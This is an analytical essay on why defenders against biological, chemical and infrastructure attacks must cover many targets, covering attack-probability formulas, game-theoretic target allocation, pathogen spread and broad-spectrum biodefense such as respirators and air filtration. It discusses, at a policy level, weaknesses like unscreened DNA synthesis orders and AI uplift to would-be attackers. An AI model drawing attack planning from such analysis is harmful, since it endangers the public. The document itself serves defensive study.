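# The Defender's Coverage Problem in Biological, Chemical and Infrastructure Attacks

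## What the coverage problem is

The coverage problem is a defender's need to protect every target and contain every release, when one failure may be enough for disaster. Governments preparing for biological, chemical and infrastructure attacks have to consider every city, station, waterworks and substation, and for a contagious disease, a release anywhere in the world. An attacker picks one place and one moment, and can often try again after a failure. People who study these threats disagree about how much this asymmetry helps the attacker, and much of their disagreement is a matter of simple probability.

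The best-known early statement of the idea comes from the Provisional Irish Republican Army (IRA), the paramilitary group that fought to end British rule in Northern Ireland. On 12 October 1984, the IRA bombed the Grand Hotel in Brighton, where Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher and her cabinet were staying for their party's conference. The bomb killed five people, but Thatcher was unhurt. In a statement addressed to her, the IRA then said, "we only have to be lucky once - you will have to be lucky always" (quoted in the chronology of CAIN, Ulster University's archive on the conflict).

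The same idea now appears in writing on computer security and artificial intelligence. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, contrasts defenders, who must secure vast systems, with attackers, who "need only succeed once". *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this the "many-to-one" problem and says it is why offense has often won historically.

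The Brighton attack fits the slogan only loosely. The IRA's bomb went off and killed five people, but the IRA called itself unlucky because its goal was to kill Thatcher. Whether one success is enough therefore depends on the attacker's goal. The attempt also took two years of planning, and police later caught the bomber, who received eight life sentences.

### Two formulas

Suppose that attackers make N independent attempts and that each has probability p of succeeding. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and all of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one success is therefore

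1 − (1 − p)^N

The one-success formula gives the chance that at least one of N attempts gets through when each has a probability p of succeeding. If a defense stops 99 of every 100 attempts, p is 1%, and the chance that at least one of 100 attempts gets through is about 63%. To hold that chance at 5%, the defender has to bring p down to about 0.05%, or one in 2,000, which is twenty times lower. When the tolerated overall risk is small, the permissible p is roughly that risk divided by N, so ten times as many attempts require a failure rate ten times lower to keep the overall risk the same.

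N can be the number of repeated attempts on one target, as in the IRA's threat, the number of separate attackers, or the number of separate sites attacked once each. The arithmetic is the same in every case, but the remedies differ because a state can surround one prime minister with bodyguards but cannot post guards at every substation.

A different formula applies when a single attack has to pass through several steps. If there are k steps, and the attacker passes each with independent probability q, the chance of passing all of them is

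q^k

If an attack has five steps and the attacker has a 50% chance of completing each one, the whole attack has about a 3% chance of success. A sixth step at the same odds halves that chance. Under this formula, the attacker must complete every step, so the defender needs to stop only one.

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, of the defense company Lockheed Martin, made this argument for computer security in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense* (2011). They divided an intrusion into seven stages, from first research on the target to the final theft or damage, and called the sequence a "kill chain", a term from US military targeting. An intruder has to complete every stage, so one effective countermeasure at any stage stops the intrusion. They concluded, contrary to what they described as conventional wisdom, that such intruders have "no inherent advantage over defenders".

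How reassuring this is depends heavily on q. Long chains mostly stop weak attackers, while an attacker who passes each of five steps 90% of the time still succeeds 59% of the time.

*Who Should We Fear More* (2020) applies the same reasoning to biology, with a model in which an actor must pass each of N steps between intent and a biological event. In its model, the few powerful actors are more likely to cause an event than the many weak ones when there are many steps, but weak actors can quickly overtake them as the number of necessary steps falls. In an invented example, weak actors are ten times as numerous as strong ones, and a weak actor passes each step half the time while a strong one passes 90% of the time. An attack is then about twice as likely to come from a strong actor if there are five steps, but about three times as likely to come from a weak one if there are two. Removing steps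 therefore raises each attacker's odds of success and increases the number of people who have a realistic chance.

### Which formula describes a given attack

Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine standard arguments that attackers have the advantage in computer conflict and nine that defenders do. The first list includes "Attackers only need one success," and the second includes "Attackers must penetrate all defenses." Both can be true at once, because an attacker can mount many campaigns but each one has to beat every defense in its way. Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) calls this structure "OR-of-ANDs," meaning that a breach needs only one path to work, but a path works only if all its steps do.

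If each attacker has the 3% chance of success from the five-step example, the chance that at least one of a hundred independent attackers succeeds is about 96%. But Lohn (2026) calculates in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* that a few more layers can offset an enormous increase in attempts. The result depends on the inputs, and people disagree about those: how many steps an attack still requires, how hard each one is, and how many separate attempts the defender has to expect.

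This result depends on the attempts being independent. Self-spreading programs already make huge numbers of attempts, but Lohn notes that against any given target they typically all fail or all succeed, because they are copies of one another. A thousand copies of one attack therefore count as roughly one attempt. The every-step formula has the same weakness when defenses share a common-mode failure, a single cause that defeats several of them at once. Five barriers that all rely on one power supply, for example, may amount to one barrier, and multiplying their separate failure rates would then badly overstate the protection.

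An attempt can also change the odds that later ones succeed. Hutchins and colleagues describe an illustrative campaign of three intrusions over about seven months. In December the defenders block the first intrusion and find that it used an exploit for a previously unknown software flaw. In March the attacker changes the delivery and evades the earlier detection, but reuses the same exploit, and the defenders stop it. By June they have countermeasures at most of the stages. In this example p falls with each attempt because the defenders learn from the ones they block. Attackers also learn from failed attempts, and then p rises.

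Lohn points out in a 2025 survey that a defender can defeat an attacker who has a deadline just by delaying them, and that an intruder who wants to stay inside a system may have to break in again each time they are removed.

Most of this analysis comes from computer security, where attempts are cheap and frequent. Biological attacks are far rarer. Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, use a rate of about one a year. At that rate, with a 1% chance of disaster per attack, the 63% in the first example is the risk over a century. The risk accumulates more slowly when N is low, but it accumulates faster if the number of capable people grows.

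Neither formula includes cost. The offense-defense balance does: it is how costly it is to attack successfully compared with preventing or limiting that attack. A defender can face a serious coverage problem and still hold the better side of the balance, if every attempt is expensive for the attacker and protection is cheap. The balance may also shift as both sides spend more, which is the subject of Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*

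### Four tasks of defense

So far "defense" has meant keeping an attack from getting through. That is only part of the work, which falls into four tasks.

- **Prevent:** stop the attack from happening, for example by securing laboratories, controlling dangerous materials or protecting a site.
- **Detect:** notice an attack that has begun. For pathogens one method is metagenomic sequencing, which means reading all the genetic material in a sample, so that analysts can find organisms they were not looking for.
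- **Contain:** limit how far the harm spreads, by isolating patients, clearing a contaminated building or cutting a failing region off from the rest of the power grid.
- **Recover:** treat the injured, clean up and restore service.

The US National Biodefense Strategy of 2022 covers much the same ground. Its aims include better detection, stopping bioterror attacks, preventing the spread of outbreaks, and recovery, according to HSToday's *New National Biodefense Strategy Lays Out Steps for Agencies*. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg's *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* divides the work by the stages of a catastrophe. It matches prevention to how a catastrophe starts to cause damage, response to how it reaches global scale, and resilience to how it reaches everyone. Resilience is the ability to keep working, or recover quickly, after an attack succeeds. Detection deserves its own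 category because most containment cannot start until somebody notices the attack, except for measures that run all the time, such as filtering indoor air.

The coverage problem rests on the premises that some attempt will get through and that one success is enough for disaster. Of the four tasks, prevention addresses the first premise, while containment and recovery address the second. The one-success formula doesn't help in assessing containment and recovery, because it gives the chance of a breach and leaves out the consequences. Lohn's survey gives everyday examples from computing, where organizations keep secure backups, manual controls and paper ballots, and leave some systems off the internet even when a connection would be convenient. These measures limit in advance how much an intruder who gets in can destroy.

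### How large one failure can grow

For contagious disease, the central quantity is the reproduction number, R, which is the average number of people one infected person infects. Outbreaks tend to grow when R is above 1 and shrink when it is below 1. If R is 2, one case leads to two, then four, and to 1,024 in the tenth round of infection. If R is 0.8, each round is on average smaller than the one before, and a single case leads to an average of five cases in total, including the first.

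Defenders can therefore miss some transmissions and still contain an outbreak, which makes containment easier than the slogan about luck suggests. If a pathogen starts with an R of 3, the outbreak will shrink when they prevent a little over two-thirds of the infections that would otherwise occur. They have to do this everywhere the disease is spreading, and for long enough. R also changes with behavior and immunity, so a figure from one city or month may not hold in another.

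Past attacks can also be a poor guide to future harm because attack sizes may have a heavy tail. In a heavy-tailed distribution, rare, very large events account for much of the total harm. Millett and Snyder-Beattie draw on earlier research in which deaths from terrorism and war follow a power law, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event rarer by the same factor. For biological and chemical terrorism, they use an estimate that this factor is about three. Each tenfold step up in size therefore adds roughly three times as much expected harm as the step below it. Even if the record is full of small attacks, almost all of the risk can lie in attacks larger than any yet seen.

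Their curve, extended all the way, gives a probability of 0.000014 that any one attack kills more than 5 billion people. They rightly call this a "naive" extrapolation, because it stretches a pattern in mostly small attacks across many orders of magnitude, and no physical law guarantees that the pattern continues. The counting is also loose. Their example of an attack with more than 1,000 casualties is the one by the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, but the great majority of those casualties were injured people who survived. The figure is a weak forecast, but it is useful for showing where the risk lies if the tail is heavy.

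Defense can lower the chance of an event or cap the harm that one event can do, and heavy tails are the reason to separate the two. Suppose an attack has a 1% chance each year of killing a million people, an average of 10,000 deaths a year. Prevention that halves the chance brings the average to 5,000, but a million people may still die next year. A cap of 100,000 deaths, with the chance of attack unchanged, brings the average to 1,000 and rules out the worst case. This holds only if the cap is a real limit. A vaccine that will probably arrive in time is valuable because it makes a million deaths less likely, but it is not a cap because it might arrive too late. How much a true cap reduces the average harm from a heavy-tailed risk depends on the level of the cap.

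Pathogens, chemicals and infrastructure failures differ most in how harm grows after the attack. A contagious pathogen multiplies, so the quantity released is a poor guide to the final toll, and a release that one country misses can reach all the others. Some biological agents do not pass from person to person, and the harm they cause depends more on the amount released. Chemicals dilute as they spread through air or water. They can kill many people near the source, but causing as many deaths as a pandemic would require successful attacks in a great many places. Infrastructure failures can cascade, as when the loss of one power line overloads its neighbors and the blackout then stops water pumps. Engineers can repair the damage, however, and the death toll depends largely on how long that takes, and therefore on the supply of spare parts and repair crews. Most people get through a blackout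 of a few hours without harm, but one that lasted for months would threaten water, food and medical care.

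## The case that attackers hold the advantage

The argument for the attacker's advantage is strongest in biology, where one missed release can grow into a pandemic without further effort from the attacker. *Exploring the Offense-Defense Balance of Biology*, by Casey Aveggio and three colleagues (RAND, August 2025), concludes that biology currently gives offense a distinct advantage. According to Turner's summary, *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025), the paper identifies five asymmetries between attackers and defenders, four of which favor the attacker.

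### Five asymmetries in biology

Speed is the most important of the five. Pathogens multiply exponentially after a release, whereas people have to discover, test, approve, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. Even the COVID-19 mRNA vaccines, which companies developed in record time, arrived long after the virus had spread worldwide. If infections double every five days, there will be 64 times as many by the time a response starts if it is delayed by 30 days.

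Cost also favors the attacker. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while the defender has to spend billions on stockpiles, response teams and billions of vaccine doses, and keep spending for as long as the threat lasts. This comparison is a little unfair to defense, because it sets the cost of one attempt against the cost of protecting everybody from all attempts. Much of the defender's spending also protects against natural outbreaks, which governments have to prepare for anyway. But governments can waste money when they spend this much. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) cites an estimate that the surge in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 returned five to eight cents of benefit per dollar.

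Defenders also face many possible threats. Scientists know of more than 1,500 human pathogens, and engineered variants would add to the list. An attacker can choose one pathogen, along with the time and place, while defenders have to be ready for all of them everywhere. The count overstates the problem because most of the 1,500 could never cause a pandemic, but a defender who develops medical countermeasures one pathogen at a time can fall behind even a short list. An attacker who knows which vaccines exist can also choose a pathogen that none of them covers.

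Attackers can also try again after a failed experiment or a plot foiled by police, while a single failure of defense could start a global catastrophe. This is the same argument as the one-success formula, and it depends on the same assumptions. Imprisoned plotters can't try again, although other groups still can.

Defenders have the advantage only in access to tools and knowledge. Governments, universities and drug companies have more money, better laboratories and open scientific exchange, whereas attackers must work in secret. This lead could shrink as biotechnology gets cheaper and AI improves. Language models can already give meaningful technical guidance across the process of engineering a pathogen, according to the Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026). But Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) quotes Steph Guerra, lead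 author of a RAND study, as saying that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

Attackers' poor access is the one advantage for defense, but it can outweigh the four for offense if hardly anyone can complete all the steps. Speed, cost and the number of threats matter only once somebody has a working weapon, and access largely determines whether anybody gets that far. In the every-step formula, poor access means a low q, the attacker's chance of completing each step. The four advantages for offense are good reasons to expect severe harm once a capable attacker acts, but they don't help much in estimating how often that will happen.

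### Why pathogens outrun the response

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues that attackers have the advantage mainly because of speed. A biological agent spreads on its own, while people have to organize detection, vaccination and treatment across large populations. Unless the response is "lightning quick", which he thinks it rarely is, much of the damage happens before a response is possible. Amodei supports work on early detection, air disinfection, protective equipment and faster vaccines, but he has limited expectations of them and concludes that preventive safeguards will be the main defense until technology shifts the balance. These include safeguards on AI models, such as those his company builds, and laws to require them.

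He is less worried about cyberattacks, even though AI-led ones have already happened on a large scale. They are much less likely to kill people, and he sees at least some hope that defense can keep up with proper investment. He doesn't explain why defense should fare better there, but one plausible reason is that a software company can send a fix to millions of machines in hours, while health workers have to vaccinate people one at a time.

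Amodei's argument applies best to defenses that start after a release, and less well to measures that run all the time, such as air filters. A response too late to stop an outbreak may still help a great deal. In the doubling example, starting ten days sooner means facing a quarter as many infections.

Faster vaccines may also make an attacker's planning harder. An article in War on the Rocks, a national security publication, points out that attackers could once count on months passing before a countermeasure appeared, and that mRNA technology makes the delay unpredictable. The article concedes that detection and delivery are harder problems, partly because people can carry a pathogen for days or weeks before falling ill.

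Amodei also fears that AI will enable unskilled people to release a plague by walking them through the work. So far, the few people with the skill to do it have mostly been highly educated, with promising careers and a lot to lose, while those who want to kill strangers in large numbers have mostly lacked the skill and discipline. With AI's help, even an extremely rare motive "only has to materialize once". As in the IRA's threat, one success is enough, but the attempts would come from a large population of strangers instead of one determined group.

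### When one domain is enough

If biology favors the attacker and computer security may not, it matters whether a strong defense in one field can make up for a weak one in another. The "single domain theorem", a term from the debate over whether well-behaved AI systems could protect people from hostile ones, is an argument that it can't. According to the theorem, if an attacker can win in one domain, and winning there is enough for a takeover, the defense fails however strong it is elsewhere. The same reasoning applies when the harm is mass death rather than a takeover.

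Suppose, for illustration, that over some period attackers have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe through biology, a 1% chance through chemicals and a 1% chance through infrastructure. If these are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 11.8%. Perfect protection against chemical and infrastructure attacks would reduce that only to 10%, because the total can never be lower than the chance in the riskiest domain.

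That much is hard to dispute, because the premise already contains the conclusion. The real disagreement is over the word "suffices".

Only some successful attacks become catastrophes. If there is a 10% chance of a release, and one release in twenty becomes a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5%. The theorem in effect treats every success as a catastrophe, so it leaves out containment and recovery, as the one-success formula does.

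Domains also depend on one another. A pandemic kills fewer people if hospitals have electricity, taps have water and officials can communicate, so strong infrastructure reduces the harm from a biological attack even though it doesn't prevent one. This dependence can hurt the defender too, because a society that could survive either of two attacks may not survive both at once.

Whether one domain is enough also depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who wants to rule afterward has to survive and then control the remaining people and machines, and a pathogen can't provide that control. If the goal is only mass death, no such control is needed, and a contagious pathogen is the most plausible example of one domain being enough. The theorem is therefore a good reason to put biology first, but a poor reason to think that defense as a whole must fail or that work on the other domains is useless,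 since many attackers have the skills for only one kind of attack.

### How protecting one target endangers another

The single domain theorem assumes that attackers can find the weak point and move to it. Terrorism researchers call this target substitution, and there is good evidence for it. Mathews and Lowenberg review studies by Walter Enders and Todd Sandler, who found that terrorists shifted from hijacking planes to kidnapping after airports installed metal detectors. Patrick Brandt and Sandler later found that attacks on businesses and private individuals increased as governments improved their defense of official and military targets.

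Powell's *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (2007) models a government that divides a fixed budget among several sites before a terrorist group decides where to strike. In the simplest version, the sites are independent, so money spent at one does not protect the others. Mathews and Lowenberg explain that an extra dollar spent at one site then lowers the expected loss there but raises it elsewhere, because an attack on another site becomes more likely.

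The solution is a minimax strategy, which makes the attacker's best option as poor as possible. The defender strengthens the most attractive target until it is no more attractive than the next one, then strengthens both together, and continues this way until the money runs out. In *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"* (2009), Powell proved more generally that when a defender divides resources among several sites and an attacker then picks where to attack, minimax is the defender's equilibrium strategy even if the two sides value the targets differently.

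In an example with invented numbers, target A is worth 100 to both sides and target B is worth 50. An attack on an undefended target always succeeds, and each $1 million spent on a target halves the expected loss there. The defender has $3 million. The attacker sees how the defender spends it and strikes wherever the expected loss is larger.

| Use of the $3 million | Expected loss if A is the target | Expected loss if B is the target | Loss from the attacker's best choice |
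|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | 12.5 | 50 | 50 |
| $2 million on A, $1 million on B | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| $1 million on A, $2 million on B | 50 | 12.5 | 50 |
| All on B | 100 | 6.25 | 100 |
| All on a measure that protects both | 12.5 | 6.25 | 12.5 |

If the defender has to protect the targets separately, the best split is 2 on A and 1 on B, which leaves an expected loss of 25 at each. Moving money from one target to the other raises the expected loss at the target that loses funding, and the attacker strikes there. Spending everything on A, the more valuable target, doubles the expected loss to 50 because the attacker strikes B.

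In the last row, the money goes to a shared measure, and each $1 million halves the expected loss at both targets. The same $3 million then leaves an expected loss of at most 12.5. Powell also studied this case, and his examples of spending that protects every site when it succeeds were border defense, intelligence and counterterrorist operations. The shared measure would match the best split of spending on local protection even if each halving cost $1.5 million instead of $1 million.

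With ten targets worth 100 each, the same $3 million budget protects much less. An equal split gives each target $300,000 and leaves an expected loss of about 81. If the defender instead spends $1 million on each of three targets, the attacker strikes one of the other seven, and the loss is 100, the same as if the defender had spent nothing. Reducing the expected loss to 25 at all ten targets would take $20 million. A shared measure would still reduce the loss to 12.5 for $3 million, and it would beat separate protection unless it cost $10 million or more per halving.

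Spreading a defensive budget across many targets leaves less for each one, which is the coverage problem in terms of money. This explains a rule of thumb in a homeland security paper recommended by the security writer Schneier (2008), which says that protection makes sense only when it is feasible for a whole class of targets and losing one of them would have large consequences. CNAS expects a similar problem in computer security, where defenders may be unable to afford the most powerful AI for all their systems while attackers can still afford to use it against one part.

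The illustration assumes that both sides value the targets equally. In *Choosing What to Protect*, Bier (2005) drops this assumption and finds that a target can be "too secure". Suppose the defender still values A at 100 and B at 50, but the attacker values A at 60 and B at 80. With no protection, the attacker strikes B and the defender loses 50. If the defender spends $1 million on B, an attack there is worth only 40 to the attacker, who switches to A, and the defender's loss doubles to 100. A second $1 million, spent on A, would send the attacker back to B and reduce the loss to 25.

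Bier also finds that as the number of locations grows, a defender can reduce the chance of a successful attack at reasonable cost only if the number of valuable targets is bounded. A power grid may well meet this condition, since the loss of any single substation would usually do limited harm. The targets for a contagious pathogen are hardly bounded, because an outbreak can start in nearly any crowded place. The model covers kinds of attack as well as places, and Bier uses smallpox as an example. Spending the entire US security budget on smallpox would make little sense, because attackers might not have the virus or might fear infecting their own communities.

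Politics can make dilution worse. According to Bier, Congress guaranteed every US state 0.75% of federal terrorism preparedness grants, so the states shared about 40% of the money equally, regardless of size or risk. Officials created a separate program to concentrate money on the largest and highest-risk cities, but it grew from seven cities to 80 within about a year. At the time, the Department of Homeland Security said it allocated resources by risk. Powell objected in *Defending Against Strategic Terrorists Over the Long Run* (2006) that the department's method did not treat terrorists as fully strategic, and that this could misdirect a significant amount of money.

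Defensive spending can help an attacker find weak points. In *Allocating Defensive Resources with Private Information about Vulnerability* (2007), Powell considers a defender who knows which sites are vulnerable and an attacker who can see only where the money goes. Spending heavily on one site makes it safer but may also reveal that it was vulnerable.

All these models assume that the attacker watches the defender and picks the best target, which real attackers often fail to do. *Empirical evidence for terrorist targeting frameworks*, from the British research center CREST, examined whether attackers in 184 UK terrorism cases from 2015 to 2021 chose targets with the features that a widely used checklist predicts. The few earlier tests used cases from other countries, and their results tended to differ from what such frameworks predict. Local protection is more valuable against an attacker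 who strikes the nearest familiar place than it is in the models. If the attacker in the ten-target example chose at random, protecting three of the targets would lower the average loss from 100 to 85 instead of leaving it unchanged. But it is risky to plan for careless attackers when most of the expected harm comes from the rare capable ones.

### Attackers face costs too

Each attempt takes money, skill and time, and every step exposes the attackers to discovery, which the slogan about luck leaves out. In the Substack essay *The Defender's Advantage*, aghuff argues that the structure of biological conflict favors defense for this reason. The attacker faces several hard constraints, such as having to engineer an agent and evade the companies that screen orders for synthetic DNA.

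The cost of mounting an attack can also deter it altogether. Mathews and Lowenberg give the attacker a fixed cost for any attack and find that the state may do best to raise security until no target is worth that cost. If an attack in the two-target illustration costs the attacker the equivalent of 30, the 2 and 1 split leaves each target worth only 25, so a rational attacker does not attack. The defender has solved the coverage problem without making either target impregnable. With ten targets and the same budget, however, each is still worth about 81, and the attack goes ahead. Dilution therefore limits deterrence by protection too, since it works only if the defender can reduce the value of every target below the attacker's cost.

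Hausken and Zhuang (2011) modeled a government that can either protect an asset or attack a terrorist group's resources. In their model, when the group has few resources, the government does best to strike them hard enough to deter any attack. This avoids the coverage problem because striking one group is easier than protecting all its possible targets, but the government has to know who the group is. In *Balancing Terrorism and Natural Disasters* (2007), Zhuang and Bier found that more protection can lead attackers to reduce their effort, but can also lead them to increase it to make up for the lower chance of damage.

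The best evidence that costs matter comes from infrastructure. According to a summary of research on cyber conflict by Harvard's Belfer Center, physical sabotage by computer often costs the attacker more than prevention costs the defender. The main case is Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged machinery at Iran's nuclear enrichment facilities. It probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran, and it was relatively ineffective. That counts against any general rule that offense is cheap, but Stuxnet was one operation against one heavily guarded site, and the states widely believed to be behind it could afford it.

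In biology, the constraints may be weaker than they look. Amodei notes that US law does not require gene synthesis companies to screen orders, and cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing a dangerous virus's sequence. He calls the argument from motive the best objection to his view. Most disturbed individuals may lack the patience for months of work, even with an AI to guide them, and they may be put off by a disease that could infect them and is hard to aim. Amodei would bet against an attack happening immediately after the means become widely available. But he considers this "very flimsy protection", because motives change and ideological terrorists have shown that they will spend years preparing.

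The cost of mounting attacks considerably weakens the case for the attacker's advantage wherever harm depends on effort. A group that wants to black out ten regions or poison ten cities has to mount close to ten operations, and each one gives the police another chance to find the group. Cost can also explain why biological attacks have been so rare. But it does much less to limit the damage from a contagious pathogen after its release, because infected people unintentionally spread it with no further effort from the attacker.

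## The case for defenses that work against any threat

A defender who lacks the resources to protect every target separately can look for one measure that protects them all, like the shared measure in the two-target example. A broad-spectrum defense also works against many threats, even when no one knows in advance which will come. People who favor such defenses accept much of the case for the attacker's advantage, but they deny that defenders need a separate defense for each agent an attacker might use.

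Andrew Snyder-Beattie's *The Four Pillars* (2025) gives the fullest version of the argument, which is about biology. Snyder-Beattie runs the biosecurity program at Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, and co-wrote the power-law estimate of deaths from biological attacks with Millett. The essay draws heavily on research by Adin Richards and Damon Binder, and Snyder-Beattie credits Carl Shulman with outlining many similar ideas earlier.

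### From a list of germs to a list of entrances

Preparing for biological attack usually means sorting pathogens into types and subtypes, judging how dangerous each one is, and developing vaccines or drugs in order of priority. Snyder-Beattie thinks this works well for natural outbreaks but is "doomed" against a determined adversary.

Defenders can't be sure that their list of threats is complete. Until recently, most lists would have left out mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules that known life uses, and immune systems might fail to recognize them. An attacker can also alter a listed pathogen. The Soviet weapons program, for example, worked on strains that would resist existing treatments. And if defenders could counter most of the listed threats, an attacker could switch to one of the others. In a companion essay, *How I think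 about catastrophic biological risk*, Snyder-Beattie writes that even medicines designed to be broad, such as antivirals that work on many viruses, might be too narrow.

US law ties part of the biodefense budget to such a list. Project BioShield, a federal fund worth hundreds of millions of dollars a year, may pay only for countermeasures against agents that the Department of Homeland Security has formally declared a threat. The department has been slow to add new ones. In rebuilding.tech's *Modernizing Civilian Defenses Against Biological Threats*, Jacob Swett and Aman Patel of the nonprofit Blueprint Biosecurity describe the restriction and say Congress should remove it.

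A pathogen can enter the human body in only a few ways: through the air, through food or drink, or through the skin and other exposed surfaces. Snyder-Beattie considers the air the hardest route to block, because the lungs have a very large surface area and people can't stop breathing, whereas they can sterilize water and cover their skin. A defense that keeps particles out of the lungs works regardless of what the particles are.

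This helps only if most of the danger comes from pathogens that infect people. Snyder-Beattie attributes more than 95% of extreme biological risk to such pathogens, less than 5% to attacks on agriculture and less than 1% to attacks that would make the planet uninhabitable. These are personal judgments, but he gives reasons for them. Crop diseases tend to spread slowly, and Richards has calculated that factories could make enough food from natural gas to keep hundreds of millions of people alive without crops. Even if all photosynthesis stopped, the atmosphere would hold enough oxygen for more than 1,000 years.

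To cause a catastrophe, a pathogen must also spread widely and eventually make people ill. It therefore leaves traces that metagenomic sequencing can in principle detect. This argument is weaker than the one about entrances, because the traces may come too late to be useful. HIV spread for decades before doctors discovered it in the 1980s.

Snyder-Beattie derives four "pillars" from these constraints. People wear protective equipment, above all respirators. They "bioharden" buildings with air filters, ultraviolet light or germ-killing vapors, so that they have somewhere safe to take the respirators off. Monitoring systems check for any pathogen, known or not. Once scientists have identified the particular threat, they develop medical countermeasures against it. The first three pillars don't require a list of threats. They are meant to give scientists time to develop the countermeasures by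 keeping power plants, waterworks and hospitals running while most people stay at home.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Snyder-Beattie separated two meanings of the claim that biology favors offense. He agrees that attacking costs less than defending, but not that attackers get through however much defenders spend, as nuclear missiles did before missile defense. He offered a thought experiment in which an attacker can release anything into a box with one person inside. The defender probably can't save that person, but if there are ten connected boxes and the attacker infects someone in the first, the defender can wall off the other nine.

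The experiment depends on the pathogen spreading only from person to person. In the worst case, mirror bacteria would persist in soil and dust, so every box would be exposed and avoiding other people would not be enough. Snyder-Beattie is less confident that ordinary respirators would suffice in that case, and people would need filtered rooms to eat and sleep in.

### Why the cost stops growing with the list

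If defenders develop a separate medicine for each of n agents, and the medicine for agent i costs cᵢ, they pay

c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

A barrier has a different cost structure. If stopping agent i takes a barrier that costs bᵢ, and every stronger barrier also stops whatever a weaker one stops, they pay only for the most demanding agent:

max(b₁, b₂, …, bₙ)

Every agent added to the list raises the cost of medicines, but it raises the cost of barriers only if it is harder to block than all the others. Barriers also cost more when more people need protection or need it for longer, so defenders still have a coverage problem, though not one that grows with every new agent. Mirror bacteria could raise the cost of barriers sharply, since protection against them would take cleaner rooms, stronger respirators and possibly food that doesn't come from fields.

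Snyder-Beattie uses smallpox to illustrate the cost of defending against a single agent. After September 11, 2001, the United States spent well over $1 billion on more than 300 million doses of smallpox vaccine, enough for everyone in the country. He estimates that an attacker might spend a thousandth or even a ten-thousandth of that. The vaccine protects against smallpox and its close relatives, and buying it was relatively cheap because it already existed. Swett and Patel say that a new medical product often takes years to develop and costs billions over its lifetime.

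A reusable respirator for each of roughly 340 million Americans would cost about $17 billion at $50 apiece, the price Snyder-Beattie's interviewer had paid, or $3.4 billion at the $10 Snyder-Beattie thinks manufacturers can reach. That is about as much as 3 to 17 vaccine purchases on the smallpox scale, so respirators would cost less than buying vaccines for any longer list of threats. However, a vaccine protects people while they eat, sleep and talk to friends, whereas a respirator works only while someone wears it properly. The cost comparison is therefore a good argument for buying respirators first but a poor one for doing without medicines, which Snyder-Beattie doesn't propose.

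His own budget is smaller because it starts with workers who can't stay at home. He cites studies that estimate there are 12 million to 45 million of them in the United States. He suggests that less than $1 billion could achieve widespread protection under the first three pillars by the end of 2027. The parts he prices are 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, emergency guidance on biohardening for $5 million to $10 million a year, and a detection program for less than about $100 million a year. With two years of the annual items, these would total about $720 million.

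That fits the budget, but the estimate assumes a low price for respirators and covers only the United States. The respirator figure works out at less than $17 each, while *The Four Pillars* gives the usual price as $20 to $80. At $50 each, the respirators alone would cost $1.5 billion. But his stated goal is for most of the world's critical workers to have a respirator within 24 hours. His interviewer guessed that there might be a billion such workers, which would mean $10 billion even at the hoped-for price.

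Work has begun on parts of the plan. According to *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, by a member of Snyder-Beattie's team, a grantee called ProEquip is working toward a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. The essay's wider goal is for at least three countries, with a combined 500 million people, to hold enough respirators by the end of 2027 to supply all their critical workers for at least six months. Biohardening is further behind. In rough tests with tape and towels, the author's colleagues reduced the particles that are hardest to filter about thirtyfold. The goal is for untrained households to achieve a thousandfold reduction and sustain it for a week. By the author's count, only about 160 people in the world work full-time on the most extreme biological risks.

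Coefficient Giving expects to make more than $100 million in biosecurity grants in 2026. That money must also cover prevention, which took most of the program's budget as of Snyder-Beattie's August 2025 interview. Unless governments or other donors contribute, the three pillars are unlikely to get close to $1 billion by the deadline.

### Clean water as a precedent

Cities have built a defense like this before. Sewers, filters and chlorine protect people from cholera, typhoid and dysentery without a separate measure for each germ, and some cities built them before they knew which germs they were fighting. London began building its new sewer system in 1859, when many officials still blamed foul air for cholera. The city's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, mainly struck the East End, where the system was unfinished. As a result of such defenses, Snyder-Beattie notes, rich countries have nearly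 eliminated water-borne epidemics, though they still have respiratory pandemics.

Economists disagree about how many lives clean water saved. In *The Role of Public Health Improvements in Health Advances*, Cutler and Miller (2005) studied 13 large US cities in the early twentieth century. Because the cities began filtering and chlorinating their water in different years, they could compare how death rates changed after each step. They attributed nearly half of the fall in total mortality, and about three-quarters of the fall in infant mortality, to clean water.

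Anderson, Charles and Rees (2022) challenged this in *Reexamining the Contribution of Public Health Efforts to the Decline in Urban Mortality*. They looked at water, sewage treatment and milk standards in 25 cities between 1900 and 1940, and found that none of these measures contributed substantially to the fall in total or infant mortality. Their larger sample is a reason to distrust the estimate of nearly half, so the precedent shouldn't rest on it.

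The argument for general defenses depends on a narrower claim, that blocking a route can stop many diseases at once, and this dispute over total mortality does not refute that claim. The analogy is less helpful on speed. Cities took decades to build their waterworks, which then protected people who only had to turn on a tap. Filters and ultraviolet lamps in buildings could work similarly for air. Stockpiled respirators are different because millions of people would have to receive them within days and then keep them on.

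### Defensive acceleration

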